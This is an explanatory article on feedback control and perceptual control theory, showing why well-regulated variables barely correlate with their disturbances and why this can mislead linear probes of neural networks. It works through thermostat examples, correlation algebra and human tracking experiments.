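# Why successful regulation hides the controlled variable from correlational probes

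## What are a controlled variable and a correlational probe?

A controlled variable is a quantity that a system keeps near a target value by acting against whatever would change it. A thermostat controls room temperature, cruise control controls a car's speed, and physiologists describe blood sugar in the same way. When such a system works well, the variable barely moves. This is a problem for anyone who studies the system through correlations, because the variable is then only weakly related to the disturbances acting on it, while the system's actions are closely related to them. Researchers in perceptual control theory, which treats behaviour as feedback control, have studied this pattern in people since the 1970s. It can also mislead researchers who examine a trained neural network's internal signals to learn what the network regulates.

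### Once round the loop

The engineering textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* starts with the example of a house heated by a gas furnace. It is 50°F outside, and at six in the morning the thermostat setting goes up from 55°F to 65°F. A sensor in the thermostat measures the room temperature. The controller subtracts that reading from the setting and, because the room is too cold, opens the gas valve. The furnace supplies heat faster than the house loses it through the walls, so the room warms and the sensor's reading rises. Marken points out in *The Study of Living Control Systems* that a closed loop has no beginning, and that descriptions start at the sensor only by custom.

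Six letters are enough to write this down. The controlled variable, here the room temperature, is p. The reference r is the target value, which the occupant sets on the dial. The error e is the reference minus the measured temperature. The action o is what the system does to influence the room, and the disturbance d is the sum of all other influences on it: cold air outside, wind, an open door, sunshine, guests. The gain k is how strongly the system acts on a given error. The chapter's furnace can only be on or off, but a heater whose output rises in proportion to the error is easier to handle, and for that heater

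e = r − p,  o = k × e,  p = o + d.

Here d is the temperature the room would have with no heating, and o is the number of degrees the heating adds. Suppose r = 65, d = 50 and k = 9. The room settles at 63.5°F, where the error is 1.5 degrees and the heater adds nine times that, or 13.5 degrees, to the 50. If d falls to 40, the room settles at 62.5°F. The room is only one degree colder after a ten-degree drop in d because the heater adds another nine degrees.

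A higher gain reduces a disturbance's effect on the controlled variable. In the textbook chapter's cruise control example, a 1% uphill grade slows the car by 5 mph if the throttle stays fixed. With feedback and a loop gain of 100 (the total amplification once around the loop), the same hill slows the car by about a twentieth of a mile per hour. Engineers cannot raise the gain without limit, because real systems respond with a delay and too much gain makes them unstable. For example, a public-address system squeals when its amplifier is turned up too far.

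The heater equations assume that the sensor reads the true temperature. *Perceptual Control Theory*, by Powers, Abbott and colleagues, uses separate constants for the sensor, the output stage and the two routes by which action and disturbance affect the controlled quantity. It also distinguishes that quantity from the perceptual signal, which is the system's internal measurement of it. If every constant except k is set to one, the two are equal and p can stand for both. In practice they can differ. In one co-author's house, new ovens were installed against the wall behind the thermostat. When dinner is baking on a cold day, the ovens warm the thermostat, so its reading stays at the setting while his study gets very cold.

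A quantity can also stay constant, or reliably reach some end state, without anything controlling it. Marken retells William James's comparison of iron filings moving towards a magnet with Romeo moving towards Juliet. A card in front of the magnet stops the filings, whereas Romeo finds a way past a wall. Only Romeo's distance from Juliet is a controlled variable, because only he changes what he does when something gets in the way. Steadiness alone is therefore poor evidence of control, which requires active opposition to disturbances.

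### A warning about the word "output"

Different fields have different names for the parts of the loop.

| Symbol | Term | In the heated house | Other names in the literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | controlled variable | room temperature | output, process variable, input quantity |
| r | reference | thermostat setting | setpoint, desired input |
| e | error | setting minus temperature | control error |
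| o | action | warming from the furnace | output, manipulated variable |
| d | disturbance | every other influence on the temperature | load |
| k | gain | warming per degree of error | controller gain |

"Output" appears in two rows. Engineers often use it for the controlled variable, as when the textbook chapter calls the room temperature the output of the house. In perceptual control theory the output is the action, so the sentence "a good controller keeps its output constant" is true only in the engineers' sense. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, traced the engineers' habit to people building control systems for their own use. Someone who buys a thermostat wants a warm room, and so thinks of the warm room as the device's output.

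The word "input" causes similar trouble. In the control diagram in Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948), the arrow marked "input" is the reference, and Powers complained that a generation of life scientists had taken it for a sensory stimulus. Powers (1993) returned to the point in *The Dispute Over Control Theory*, writing that a behavioural scientist who sees "input" and "output" in a diagram reads them as sensory input and behavioural output, so the control system looks like a stimulus-response device with a feedback loop attached.

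### Perceptual control theory

Perceptual control theory (PCT) is an account of behaviour that treats living things as control systems. Its founder, William T. Powers, was a control engineer who, according to The Psychologist, had worked closely with negative feedback devices during and after the Second World War. He published the first major statement of the theory with two colleagues in 1960. Its central claim is that organisms control what they perceive rather than what they do. In Powers's words, "Control systems, however, control input, not output." Organisms vary their actions as much as circumstances require to keep the perceived result constant.

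Powers and his co-authors illustrate the claim with a computer demonstration. A participant uses a mouse to trace a white dot around a red rectangle while the program distorts the relation between the mouse's movement and the dot's. The dot follows the rectangle, but the participant's hand moves in an almost perfect circle. Participants believe throughout that they are moving the mouse along the rectangle.

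The theory also places the reference inside the organism, so an experimenter cannot set it directly. The experimenter can ask a subject to hold a cursor on a mark, but the subject can choose to hold it a fixed distance to one side, and the experimenter can then only stop and repeat the instructions. An outside observer has to infer both the reference and the controlled variable from behaviour. For Marken, much of the research programme is finding out which variables an organism controls.

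In 1978 Powers warned against assuming that any given example of behaviour involves control, but by 2011 he and his colleagues were writing that a careful look suggests all behaviour does. The statistical problem doesn't depend on how much behaviour involves control, because it arises wherever a system controls a variable well, as when a thermostat controls room temperature.

### Variance, correlation and R²

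If someone reads a room's temperature five times and gets 66, 68, 70, 72 and 74°F, the average is 70°F. The variance measures how far the readings spread around that average. It is the average of their squared distances from 70, which is 8 here. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 2.8°F, and is in the same unit as the readings.

Suppose an instrument predicts 67, 67, 70, 73 and 73 for the same five moments. Correlation measures how closely two series move together, from −1 (exactly opposed) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (perfectly in step). It is the average, over all moments, of the product of the two series' departures from their means, divided by the product of their standard deviations. For these numbers, the correlation is 0.95.

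R² is the share of a variable's variance that a prediction accounts for. The instrument is off by one degree at four of the five moments and exact at the other, so its mean squared error is 0.8. The variance is 8, so a tenth of it is unexplained and R² is 0.90. R² also equals the square of the correlation here, because the prediction is a straight line fitted to the same data by least squares.

On other data the two measures can differ. An instrument that always read exactly five degrees too high would correlate perfectly with the temperature, yet its average squared error would be 25 and its R² about −2.1. Guessing the average temperature every time would score zero, so a negative R² means the readings are less accurate than that guess. R² has no units because it compares the errors with the variable's own spread, so a reader who sees only the R² cannot tell how large the errors were in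 degrees.

### How a decoding probe works

A correlational probe is any method of looking for a variable through statistical association in passively recorded data. A psychologist who correlates stimuli with responses is using one. In neural network research, the usual form is the decoding probe, a simple model used to predict a variable from the network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it runs. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the "linear classifier probe" as a tool for studying individual layers, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces closely related experiments on word representations back to 2015.

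The procedure begins with a trained network whose weights are fixed. The researcher runs it and records the activations of some layer at every moment. The natural way to run a controller is to let it drive its own feedback loop, which yields "on-policy" data. *SleepWalking* (2026), a study of legged robots that walk without cameras or other terrain sensors, froze a trained humanoid controller and recorded three successive layers of 256, 256 and 128 numbers, the last of which comes just before the action.

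Each saved moment then needs a label, which is the true value of the variable. Simulators make this easy because they hold the exact state of the world. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) pairs the activations from each full episode with the simulator's state at the same moments and trains a separate probe for every coordinate of that state.

Next comes the fit. A linear probe predicts the variable as a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant,

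p̂ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b,

where the h's are the activations and p̂ is the predicted value. Least squares picks the weights w and the constant b that make the average squared error as small as possible. Many researchers prefer ridge regression, which does the same but adds a penalty on large weights, so that the probe is less apt to latch on to accidents of the sample. They keep the probe simple on purpose. If a weighted sum is enough to recover the variable, the network has presumably already done the work of computing it, whereas a powerful probe might do that work itself.

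Finally, the researcher scores the probe on data not used in the fit, since a model with hundreds of weights can match its training data by luck. Researchers commonly fit on 80% of the episodes and score on the remaining 20%. They keep each episode entirely in one set because neighbouring moments in an episode are nearly identical. For a categorical variable, the score is the percentage the probe gets right. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025), which probes a robot-control model, uses R² because its quantities are continuous, unlike the discrete board positions of earlier probing work. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* instead reports average errors in degrees and centimetres, and these errors do not depend on how widely the variable ranged.

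*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) gives an example of a successful probe. It re-examined LeWorldModel, a network that learns to predict how a scene will change, in an arena of two rooms joined by a door. On 4,000 frames with an 80/20 split, a ridge probe recovered the agent's position with an R² of 0.9977 and a correlation of 0.9988. A small neural network used as the probe reached 0.9994, so the linear probe missed very little.

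### From score to representation

Researchers usually read a high score as evidence that the network represents the variable, or at least holds the information in an easily readable form. *SleepWalking* reports a score of 0.97 for the robot's previous action in the controller, and concludes from its scores that such information "remains linearly accessible near the action output". This claim is modest, because a network may carry information that it never uses, which is the best-known weakness of probes.

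Some researchers also infer from a low score that a representation is absent. Belinkov quotes a 2018 paper in which "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state", and an earlier paper with similar reasoning. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) more cautiously write that low accuracy suggests either that the information is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough. They list "not encoded" among the conclusions nobody should draw from a low score alone.

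Both of their explanations concern the network or the probe. A low score can also come from the data, if the variable hardly changed during recording. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) encountered a version of this problem with agents that learn to steer a hidden machine with a small number of possible states. If an agent keeps the machine in only a few of those states, always guessing the most common one may already score well, leaving the probe little room to improve on that guess. Allchin warns that an on-policy score therefore depends on both how well the network tracks the state and how narrowly the agent confines it, and so also tests the networks on random play.

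Allchin's agents keep the state within a limited range as a by-product of seeking reward. Thermostats, and controllers trained to hold a speed, an angle or a temperature steady, do so by design. If a system's job is to keep the labelled variable from varying, what can we infer from a probe's score about whether the system represents that variable?

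## Why does good control remove the correlation with disturbances?

High gain alone does not remove the correlation. With the proportional heater described earlier, the room temperature still rises and falls exactly in step with d, at a tenth of the size, and without noise their correlation is 1. A higher gain would make the swings smaller but leave the correlation at 1. Powers and colleagues give the general rule that once a loop has settled, a disturbance's effect on the perceptual signal is divided by one plus the loop gain, and dividing a signal by a constant doesn't change its correlations.

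The correlation fades in controllers that accumulate error. Such a controller keeps raising the heating for as long as the room is too cold, and keeps lowering it for as long as the room is too warm. Engineers call it an integrating controller, because its action is the running total, or integral, of its past errors. In symbols,

do/dt = k(r − p),  p = o + d,

where do/dt is the rate at which the action changes. The gain k now says how fast the action changes for a given error, so its unit is "per hour" or "per second". If d stays constant, the action stops changing only when the error is zero. The room then reaches 65°F exactly, whereas the proportional heater settled at 63.5°F.

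### A house over one day

Suppose d, the temperature the room would have without heating, swings smoothly by ten degrees either side of its average every 24 hours and peaks at three in the afternoon. Let k be 2.6 per hour, so that one degree of error changes the heating's contribution by 2.6 degrees per hour. With these values, the two equations give a room temperature that swings only one degree either side of the thermostat setting.

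The timing of that small swing matters more than its size. The room is warmest at about twenty past nine in the morning, shortly after d is rising fastest. By three in the afternoon, when d peaks, the room is only a tenth of a degree above the setting. The heating reaches its minimum about twenty minutes later, so it moves opposite to d with a short delay. The remaining error depends mainly on how fast d is changing and hardly at all on d's level. Over the whole day, the correlation between the room temperature and d is 0.10.

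### A signal and its own rate of change

More generally, a signal that stays within fixed limits is uncorrelated with its own rate of change in the long run. It passes any given level on the way up about as often as on the way down, so its level does not show whether it is rising or falling.

Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, proves this in a few lines. The product of o and do/dt is the rate of change of o²/2. Its average over a stretch of time T is therefore

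[o(T)² − o(0)²] / 2T.

If o stays within limits, the numerator does too, and the average shrinks towards zero as T grows. The average of do/dt shrinks to zero for the same reason, and so the correlation does as well. If o returns to its starting value at the end of a finite stretch, the correlation over that stretch is exactly zero. Without limits on o, the correlation need not shrink. For example, the function eᵗ grows forever and equals its own rate of change, so its correlation with that rate is 1.

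Kennaway's physical example is a capacitor connected to a variable voltage supply. The current through the capacitor is proportional to the rate at which the voltage changes. The voltage alone determines the current, without noise, yet the two are uncorrelated.

If we measure temperature relative to the thermostat setting, r is zero and the control loop gives do/dt = −k × p. The controlled variable p is then the rate of change of the action o multiplied by a negative constant, so p and o are uncorrelated. A scatter plot of the two shows no slope, even though the action directly affects the controlled variable.

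Economists ran into the same result when they tried to judge government policy from statistics. Peston (1972), in *The Correlation between Targets and Instruments*, describes a dispute over whether the correlation between public spending and the use of industrial capacity reveals how well stabilisation policy works. He notes that Kareken and Solow had earlier made the related argument against Milton Friedman that under a perfectly successful monetary policy, changes in money (the action) would have zero correlation with the level of economic activity (the controlled variable).

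### One divided by the control ratio

The correlation between p and d now takes three lines of algebra. Because p = o + d, the disturbance is d = p − o. When two signals are uncorrelated, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances, so

var(d) = var(p) + var(o).

The covariance of two signals is the average product of their departures from their means. The covariance of p with d is its covariance with p − o, and since p and o have none, it is simply var(p). Dividing by the two standard deviations (sd) gives

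corr(p, d) = var(p) / [sd(p) × sd(d)] = sd(p) / sd(d).

Without control, p would equal d. The ratio sd(d)/sd(p) is therefore the control ratio, and

corr(p, d) = 1 / control ratio.

The same steps give corr(o, d) = −sd(o)/sd(d), which equals −√(1 − 1/(control ratio)²). If a controller cuts the variation to a tenth, the correlation is 0.10 between p and d and −0.995 between o and d, the same values as for the house.

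Martin Taylor, one of Powers's co-authors, derived this result in a 1998 note and asked readers to look for a mistake because the analysis seemed too simple to him. He drew the signals as the sides of a right-angled triangle. The length of each side is the signal's standard deviation, and the cosine of the angle between two sides is the correlation between their signals. The disturbance is the hypotenuse, and the shorter sides are p and the accumulated p, which is the action rescaled with its sign reversed. As control improves, the side for p shrinks and the other short side gets closer to the disturbance in length and direction. The angle between p and the disturbance widens towards 90 degrees, so their correlation falls towards zero.

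Taylor's stated conditions are that the controller is a perfect integrator, the loop has no delay, and everything else in the loop only adds signals or multiplies them by constants. He called 1/(control ratio) a maximum for the correlation because noise lowers it and a reference that varies independently of d can raise it only by accident.

In *Powers of Perceptual Control*, Taylor (2023) measures the quality of control as the variance of the disturbance divided by the variance of the error. With a fixed reference, this is the control ratio squared, and its inverse is the R² from a linear regression of p on d. At a control ratio of 10, the disturbance accounts for only 1% of the variance of p, which it would have determined completely without the controller.

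### A simulated loop

Kennaway, a computer scientist at the University of East Anglia, simulated this loop with k = 100 per second, r = 0 and a disturbance with a standard deviation of 1. The disturbance wandered smoothly and at random, with no correlation between values more than a second apart. The controller needed only about a hundredth of a second to respond, so it had ample time to keep up. Over a run of 1,000 seconds, in steps of a thousandth of a second, the correlations were

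- −0.999 between the action and the disturbance,
- 0.002 between the action and the controlled variable, and
- 0.043 between the controlled variable and the disturbance.

(A sentence after Kennaway's table names the wrong pairs as near zero. In the table, both small correlations involve p.)

The control ratio in the run was 23.2. One divided by 23.2 is 0.043, as the derivation requires, and the formula for the action gives −0.999. The 0.002 discrepancy probably comes from the simulation's finite time step.

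Kennaway treats the correlation of 0.043 as indistinguishable from zero. Chance correlations between independent random waveforms of the same kind and length have a standard deviation of 0.023, so he counts anything below about 0.05 as not significant. That rule is sensible for someone who has only one recording and knows nothing about the loop. But p is not independent of d, and Kennaway also reports that his figures change only in the third decimal place from run to run. A correlation that stays near 0.043 in every run is small but not zero, and anyone who knows the control ratio can predict it.

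The near-perfect correlation is between two signals with no direct connection. The controller has no sensor for d, which reaches it only through p, and p is almost uncorrelated with both signals. In his forum post *Causality does not imply correlation*, Kennaway presented this pattern as a puzzle, asking which of three variables causes which. A and C have a correlation below −0.99, and B correlates with neither. A is not caused by the others, and nothing outside the three influences more than one of them. A reader who had tried the perceptual control demonstrations recognised a feedback loop, with A as the disturbance, B as the error and C as the action. Many methods of inferring causes from data would miss the loop because they assume "faithfulness", roughly that causally connected variables are correlated. Weinberger (2023) points out in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal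 Inference* that self-regulating systems violate this assumption by design.

The strong correlation can mislead an investigator as easily as the weak one. Kennaway imagines someone who puts a candle near a thermostat and finds that the rest of the room gets colder. The thermostat responds to its own temperature, and a candle, a crowd of guests and warm weather all have the same effect on it. An investigator who has found the furnace but not the thermostat would see only that the heating drops when the candle is there, and would naturally look for a way the furnace detects candles, which doesn't exist.

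The action closely matches the disturbance d even though the controller never measures d. The action is k times the running total of past errors, and whenever that total is too small for the action to cancel d, some error remains and the total keeps growing. Kennaway rejects the common idea that a controller senses the disturbance and calculates the action needed to offset it, because any disturbance it failed to sense would then act unopposed.

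### How gain and speed set the size

The control ratio depends on how quickly the disturbance changes as well as on the gain. The relation is simple for one common kind of random disturbance, in which the correlation between the value of d now and its value s seconds ago is e^(−as). This correlation decays at rate a, so with a = 1 per second, values one second apart have a correlation of 0.37.

The integrating controller's action is a weighted total of past disturbances with the sign reversed, in which the weight of the value from s seconds ago is k × e^(−ks). Multiplying by the disturbance's own memory and adding up over all s gives a covariance between o and d of −var(d) × k/(a + k). Because o and p are uncorrelated, this covariance is also −var(o). The action therefore has a share k/(a + k) of the disturbance's variance, which leaves a/(a + k) for p, and

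corr(p, d) = √(a / (a + k)).

This formula and the figures below, for a = 1, are worked out here from the loop equations and do not come from Kennaway or Taylor.

| Gain k | Control ratio | corr(p, d) | corr(o, d) | Variance of p as a share of d's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 50% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 0.30 | −0.95 | 9% |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.10 | −0.995 | 1% |

At a gain of 1, the controller responds no faster than the disturbance changes, and it removes only half the variance. If the disturbance is ten times faster than that, there is hardly any control, and the correlation between p and d is 0.95. Kennaway also found quite different correlations when he made his disturbances faster than the loop could follow.

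With k = 100, the control ratio is 10 in the table and 23.2 in Kennaway's simulation, because his disturbance was smooth and the table's is jagged. Some of the jagged disturbance's fluctuations are too quick for any finite gain to cancel. When d is smooth and slow, p is close to the rate of change of d divided by k, so a tenfold increase in gain cuts the correlation tenfold. For the jagged disturbance, the same increase cuts it only by a factor of about three. A researcher can therefore predict the size of the correlation from the control ratio if the loop meets Taylor's conditions, but not from the gain alone.

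### When the integrator leaks or the loop has a delay

Real controllers often forget. In a leaky integrator the accumulated action drains away at some rate L when no error sustains it:

do/dt = k(r − p) − L × o.

With r = 0, p is no longer proportional only to the action's rate of change. It also contains a part proportional to the action itself, with the opposite sign. That part correlates with d, so the correlation between p and d can rise above 1/(control ratio), as Taylor noted in 1998. He added that the effect shows up with slow disturbances, since a leaky integrator handles fast ones almost like a perfect integrator.

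The effect can be large. With k = 100 and a = 1 from the table, adding a leak of L = 1 per second leaves the control ratio at 10 but doubles the correlation from 0.10 to 0.20. If the disturbance is then made a hundred times slower, with a = 0.01, the control ratio rises to 71. The correlation between p and d also rises, to 0.71, even though 1/(control ratio) is only 0.014. For slow disturbances, a leaky integrator behaves like the proportional heater with a gain of k/L, and in the heater p is a perfect small copy of d. These figures are also calculated here from the loop equations.

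Good control does not by itself guarantee a small correlation between the controlled variable and the disturbance. The size of the correlation depends on how long the controller retains past errors compared with how long the disturbances last, and on how much else moves the controlled variable. This matters for the study of people because Taylor's book reports that when researchers fit a leaky-integrator model to human tracking, the leak is almost certainly above zero.

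Kennaway delayed the action's effect on the controlled variable and found that the loop stays stable only if the gain is below about one divided by the delay. With k = 100 per second, the delay must be less than about a hundredth of a second. He reports that within that limit the correlations and the control ratio hardly change, even if one shifts the signals in time before comparing them.

A perfect integrator's action remains uncorrelated with p whatever the delay, because p still sets the action's rate of change. The delay does change the correlation between p and d. For a short lag and a smooth disturbance, the loop equations give a correlation of roughly (1 − k × lag)/(control ratio). A lag of 0.005 seconds would reduce Kennaway's 0.043 to about 0.02. He would count both as zero, so this agrees with his report. With longer lags, the loop begins to amplify some frequencies, and p can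 vary more than it would under the disturbance alone. Taylor commented that such a loop is oscillating and no longer controlling.

### Which signals vary?

A signal must vary to correlate with anything, so someone recording from a controller needs to know which of its signals vary. With a fixed reference, the error is a constant minus the controlled variable p, so it varies exactly as much as p. In Kennaway's simulation, both have a standard deviation of 1/23.2, or 0.043, compared with 1 for the disturbance and 0.999 for the action. Nearly all the variation inside an integrating controller is in the action, which is a copy of the disturbance with its sign reversed and has almost no correlation with p.

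In a proportional controller with a fixed reference, the action is an amplified, inverted copy of p, so anyone who records the action can recover p exactly. In the integrating controller, a straight line fitted from the action to p at the same moment predicts nothing. Two thermostats, one of each kind, could keep a room equally steady, but a straight-line fit to the heating record would recover the room's temperature only with the proportional one.

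A moving reference changes which signals vary. In his second example, Kennaway kept the integrating controller and let r wander in the same way as d but independently of it. The controlled variable followed the reference with a correlation of 0.998. It varied as much as the reference, and only the error stayed small, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. The action now had to both follow the reference and cancel the disturbance, so it was close to r − d. It correlated at 0.717 with r and at −0.718 with d. Two equal and independent influences should give correlations of magnitude 0.707, and the difference arose because r and d correlated at −0.032 in this run. The correlation between the action and the error, the only signal that drives it, was −0.002.

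The correlation of 0.998 matters to anyone looking for p inside such a system. It gives an R² of 0.996, so a signal that merely copied the reference would predict the controlled variable almost perfectly without measuring it. Moving the reference makes the controlled variable vary, but almost all of that variation follows the reference.

Kennaway's fourth example combines a proportional controller with an environment that does the accumulating. Cruise control is roughly like this, because the engine's push builds up into speed. The equations are

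o = k(r − p),  p = d₂ + the running total of (o + d₁).

One disturbance, d₁, adds to the action before the accumulation, as a hill adds to or subtracts from the engine's push. The other, d₂, shifts the controlled variable directly. The reference, r, must have varied in this example, although Kennaway describes it as constant. His table shows a correlation of 0.997 between p and r, which would be impossible if r were constant.

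The action necessarily correlates perfectly with the error, but it correlates at −0.527 with d₁ and at only −0.031 with d₂. To keep p close to r, the controller has to cancel d₁ for as long as it lasts but respond to d₂ only while d₂ is changing. The action therefore contains the rate of change of d₂, and a signal is uncorrelated with its own rate of change. The correlation of −0.527 with d₁ is also consistent with a moving reference being a third influence on the action, since three influences of equal size would give −0.58 and two would give −0.71.

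| Loop | Controlled variable p | Error e | Action o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrating, r fixed (Example 1) | barely varies | barely varies | mirrors d (−0.999) |
| Integrating, r varying (Example 2) | follows r (0.998) | barely varies | close to r − d |
| Proportional, r varying (Example 4) | follows r (0.997) | barely varies | amplified e (1.000) |

In the fourth example, p correlates with d₁ at only 0.008, largely because the moving reference makes p vary so much that the small effect of d₁ is hard to detect. The error, which excludes the reference's movement, correlates with d₁ at −0.527. If the reference were fixed, p would correlate with d₁ at least that strongly, with the opposite sign. Similarly, a car under good cruise control slows a little on every climb, so its speed correlates with the slope of the road. Its speed hardly correlates with the speed it would have had without the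 controller, because that speed depends on the sum of all the slopes so far.

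## What have tracking experiments with people shown?

People who hold a cursor still on a screen produce almost the same correlations as Kennaway's simulated loop. In his 1978 paper, Powers used a task that engineering psychologists call compensatory tracking. A practised participant watched a display on which a short bar of light, the cursor, could move up and down over a fixed grid of dots. The participant held a stick that pivoted near the elbow and, in the first experiment, was told to keep the cursor level with the middle row of dots.

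A computer set the cursor's position sixty times a second by adding the stick's position to a slowly changing random number. As in the heated house, p = o + d, where p is now the cursor's position, o is the stick's position and d is the random number. The screen didn't show d, so the participant could see where the cursor was, but not how much of its position came from the stick and how much from the computer. Each run lasted a minute and had a new disturbance. Powers had started with sine waves, but he switched to random disturbances because a critic suggested that participants were memorising the waves.

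The cursor typically strayed from its mark by about 2% of the full scale, and the stick mirrored the disturbance to within the same margin. The correlation between the cursor and either the stick or the disturbance was normally below 0.1. The stick and the disturbance were negatively correlated, normally with a magnitude above 0.99, and Powers could often reach 0.998 himself in the simpler experiments.

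These values are close to those derived for an integrating controller. A correlation of −0.998 between action and disturbance implies a control ratio of about 16, and therefore a correlation of 0.06 between the controlled variable and the disturbance. At −0.99, the ratio is about 7 and the second correlation is 0.14, slightly more than Powers reports. He also thought that his participants' actions looked proportional to their accumulated error, although he did not fit a precise model.

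Powers does not give the number of participants or runs. There seem to have been several participants, since he mentions "most subjects" and a few who complained about the equipment. But *An investigation of the proof-of-concept for a perceptual control approach* (Parker, 2018), a thesis that reviews 13 tracking studies, lists Powers as the only participant. Either way, his correlations are typical values from long experience with the task, not results from a defined sample.

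### What a bystander would conclude

Powers (1979), in *The Nature of Robots*, described a version of the tracking experiment that readers of the computer magazine *BYTE* could program at home. One handle moved three cursors from side to side, and a separate disturbance also moved each one. The participant chose one cursor and held it still. The correlation between the handle and the chosen cursor was typically about 0.1, while the correlation between the handle and that cursor's disturbance was about 0.995 in absolute value.

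Like Kennaway's investigator with the candle, an analyst who ran a standard statistical test on these records would pick the disturbance as the cause of the participant's behaviour and discard the cursor as irrelevant. Powers then imagines adding a moving mark to the screen that shows the size of the disturbance. The participant could ignore the mark and do just as well. But a bystander would see the hand moving in step with the mark while the cursor hardly moved, and would naturally conclude that the participant was responding to the mark.

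Even the strong correlation between stick position and disturbance reveals little about the person. In another of the 1978 experiments, Powers changed the stick's effect on the cursor, so that a small movement near the centre had only a third of the effect it had at the edges. Most participants noticed nothing, and the cursor stayed as steady as before. But the graph of stick position against disturbance changed from a straight line to a curve. The curve was the inverse of the new relation between stick and cursor, because participants had to move the stick to wherever it would cancel the disturbance. An experimenter could mistake this property of the apparatus for a law of human behaviour, an error Powers called the behavioural illusion.

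Powers also studied people controlling to a moving reference, like those in Kennaway's simulations, by asking participants to move the cursor in a slow, regular rhythm. Without a disturbance, the stick moved in the same rhythm as the cursor. When the disturbance began, the cursor kept its rhythm and the stick's movements became irregular. Someone who recorded only the hand would have seen the behaviour become disorderly while the participant was working to keep the cursor's rhythm the same.

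### Comparing expected and observed variance

Powers put four cursors side by side to find out which of several variables a person controls. Each cursor had an independent disturbance. The participant's stick moved all four by the same amount, but pushed the first and third in the opposite direction to the second and fourth. The participant chose one cursor and held it steady while the other three wandered.

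Powers measured control by comparing two variances for each cursor. The observed variance, V_obs, comes directly from the recording. The expected variance, V_exp, is the variance the cursor would have if the stick moved as it did but without any relation to that cursor's disturbance. It is therefore the variance of the stick's effect plus the variance of the disturbance. The stability factor is

S = 1 − √(V_exp / V_obs).

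Suppose the stick's effect and the disturbance each have a variance of 50, so V_exp is 100, and the cursor's observed variance is 4. The ratio is 25, its square root is 5, and S is −4. The cursor's standard deviation is 2 instead of the expected 10. An S of zero means that the actions neither stabilize nor destabilize the cursor, and a positive S means that they make it vary more.

Powers typically found values between −4 and −9 for controlled cursors. Values for the other cursors ranged between −1 and +1 in short runs and were close to zero in ten-minute runs. He claimed that, given the controlled cursors' values, the chance that no control was present was between one in thousands and one in billions, but he did not show the calculation. His disturbance contained little variation faster than 0.2 cycles per second, so a one-minute run held only about 24 independent values of it, however often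 the computer sampled. Sizeable correlations can arise by chance in so short a record, which is presumably why the values for the uncontrolled cursors varied so much.

The stability factor and the control ratio measure nearly the same thing on different scales. When control is good, the action varies about as much as the disturbance, so V_exp is about twice the variance of d, and the square root in the formula is about 1.4 times the control ratio. An S of −9 corresponds to a control ratio of about 7 and a correlation of −0.99 between stick and disturbance. An S of −4, the weaker end of Powers's range, corresponds to a control ratio of only about 3.5 and a correlation of −0.96, which is worse tracking than the correlations he calls normal indicate.

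### The Test for the Controlled Variable

The variance comparison is one version of a general procedure, the Test for the Controlled Variable. Mansell and Huddy (2018), in *The Assessment and Modeling of Perceptual Control*, set it out in four steps. With the calculation of the expected effect as a step of its own, it runs as follows:

1. Propose a variable that the person may be controlling.
2. Work out how much a particular disturbance would change that variable if the person did nothing to oppose it.
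3. Apply the disturbance.
4. Compare the actual change with the expected one. If they are about equal, the person is not controlling this variable, and the experimenter returns to step 1.
5. If the change is much smaller than expected, try other disturbances, and revise the proposal if the person fails to resist one of them.

Powers also checked whether the person senses the variable. When he covered the controlled cursor with a strip of cardboard, the person stopped controlling it. Covering the other cursors had no effect.

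Without the second step, an experimenter could judge only by the variable's steadiness. In Powers's display, the dots in the background grid never moved because the computer drew them in fixed places, so a search for the steadiest thing on the screen would pick them over the cursor. An uncontrolled cursor would be just as steady if its disturbance were switched off and the stick lay still. In both cases the expected change is zero, so the lack of movement isn't evidence of control.

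A variable can also be steady because something else is controlling it. If Powers's computer had secretly cancelled its own disturbance, the cursor would have stayed near its mark whatever the participant was trying to do. But the stick would not have mirrored the disturbance, and the cardboard would have made no difference.

The test can reject a proposed variable, but the experimenter still has to think of the right one. In his last experiment, Powers asked participants to hold constant some aspect of the four-cursor display other than the position of a single cursor, without telling them which. Many were baffled at first. One possibility was to keep the first and fourth cursors level with each other. Both cursors then moved up and down together, so the controlled variable was the difference between their positions. Participants could also keep three cursors in a straight line or hold a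 fixed angle between them. Powers counted 16 such possibilities, and an experimenter who tested only the four cursor positions would miss all of them. Participants could control only one at a time because the stick moved in only one dimension.

Later researchers studied control of perceptions other than positions and angles. Marken, Mansell and Khatib (2013), in *Motor Control as the Control of Perception*, asked 16 undergraduates to control a shape, a motion or a sequence in the same animated display. Mansell and Carey (2015), in *A perceptual control revolution?*, report that the more complex perceptions took longer to control even though participants made the same movement for all of them.

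### Two variables that fit the same behaviour

Some variables are so closely related that a person who resists disturbances to one also resists disturbances to the other. Marken studied such a pair in pursuit tracking, where a person moves a cursor to follow a moving target. The target and cursor moved up and down in separate columns, some distance apart. The person could be controlling the vertical distance between them, which is the obvious candidate, or the angle of the imaginary line that joins them. Both are zero when the cursor is level with the target, and any movement of the target disturbs both.

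Changing the width of the gap between the columns affects the angle but not the vertical distance, so it should help show which of the two people control. However, the usual form of the test was ruled out because participants could not change the width and so could not resist that disturbance. Marken instead built two simulated trackers, one controlling distance and the other controlling angle, and compared them with people at different widths. Both simulations used leaky integration. Two participants, M.T. and R.M. (presumably Marken himself), tracked an easy and a difficult target at each of five widths, from zero to 980 pixels (20 centimetres). Each of the ten trials lasted a minute.

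Both participants tracked less accurately as the columns moved apart, and so did the angle model. When the vertical distance is small, the angle is roughly that distance divided by the width, so doubling the width halves the angle that a given distance produces, which halves the gain of the loop. The distance model performed about equally well at every width. Averaged over the two participants, R² between human and simulated performance was 0.99 for the angle model and 0.51 for the distance model.

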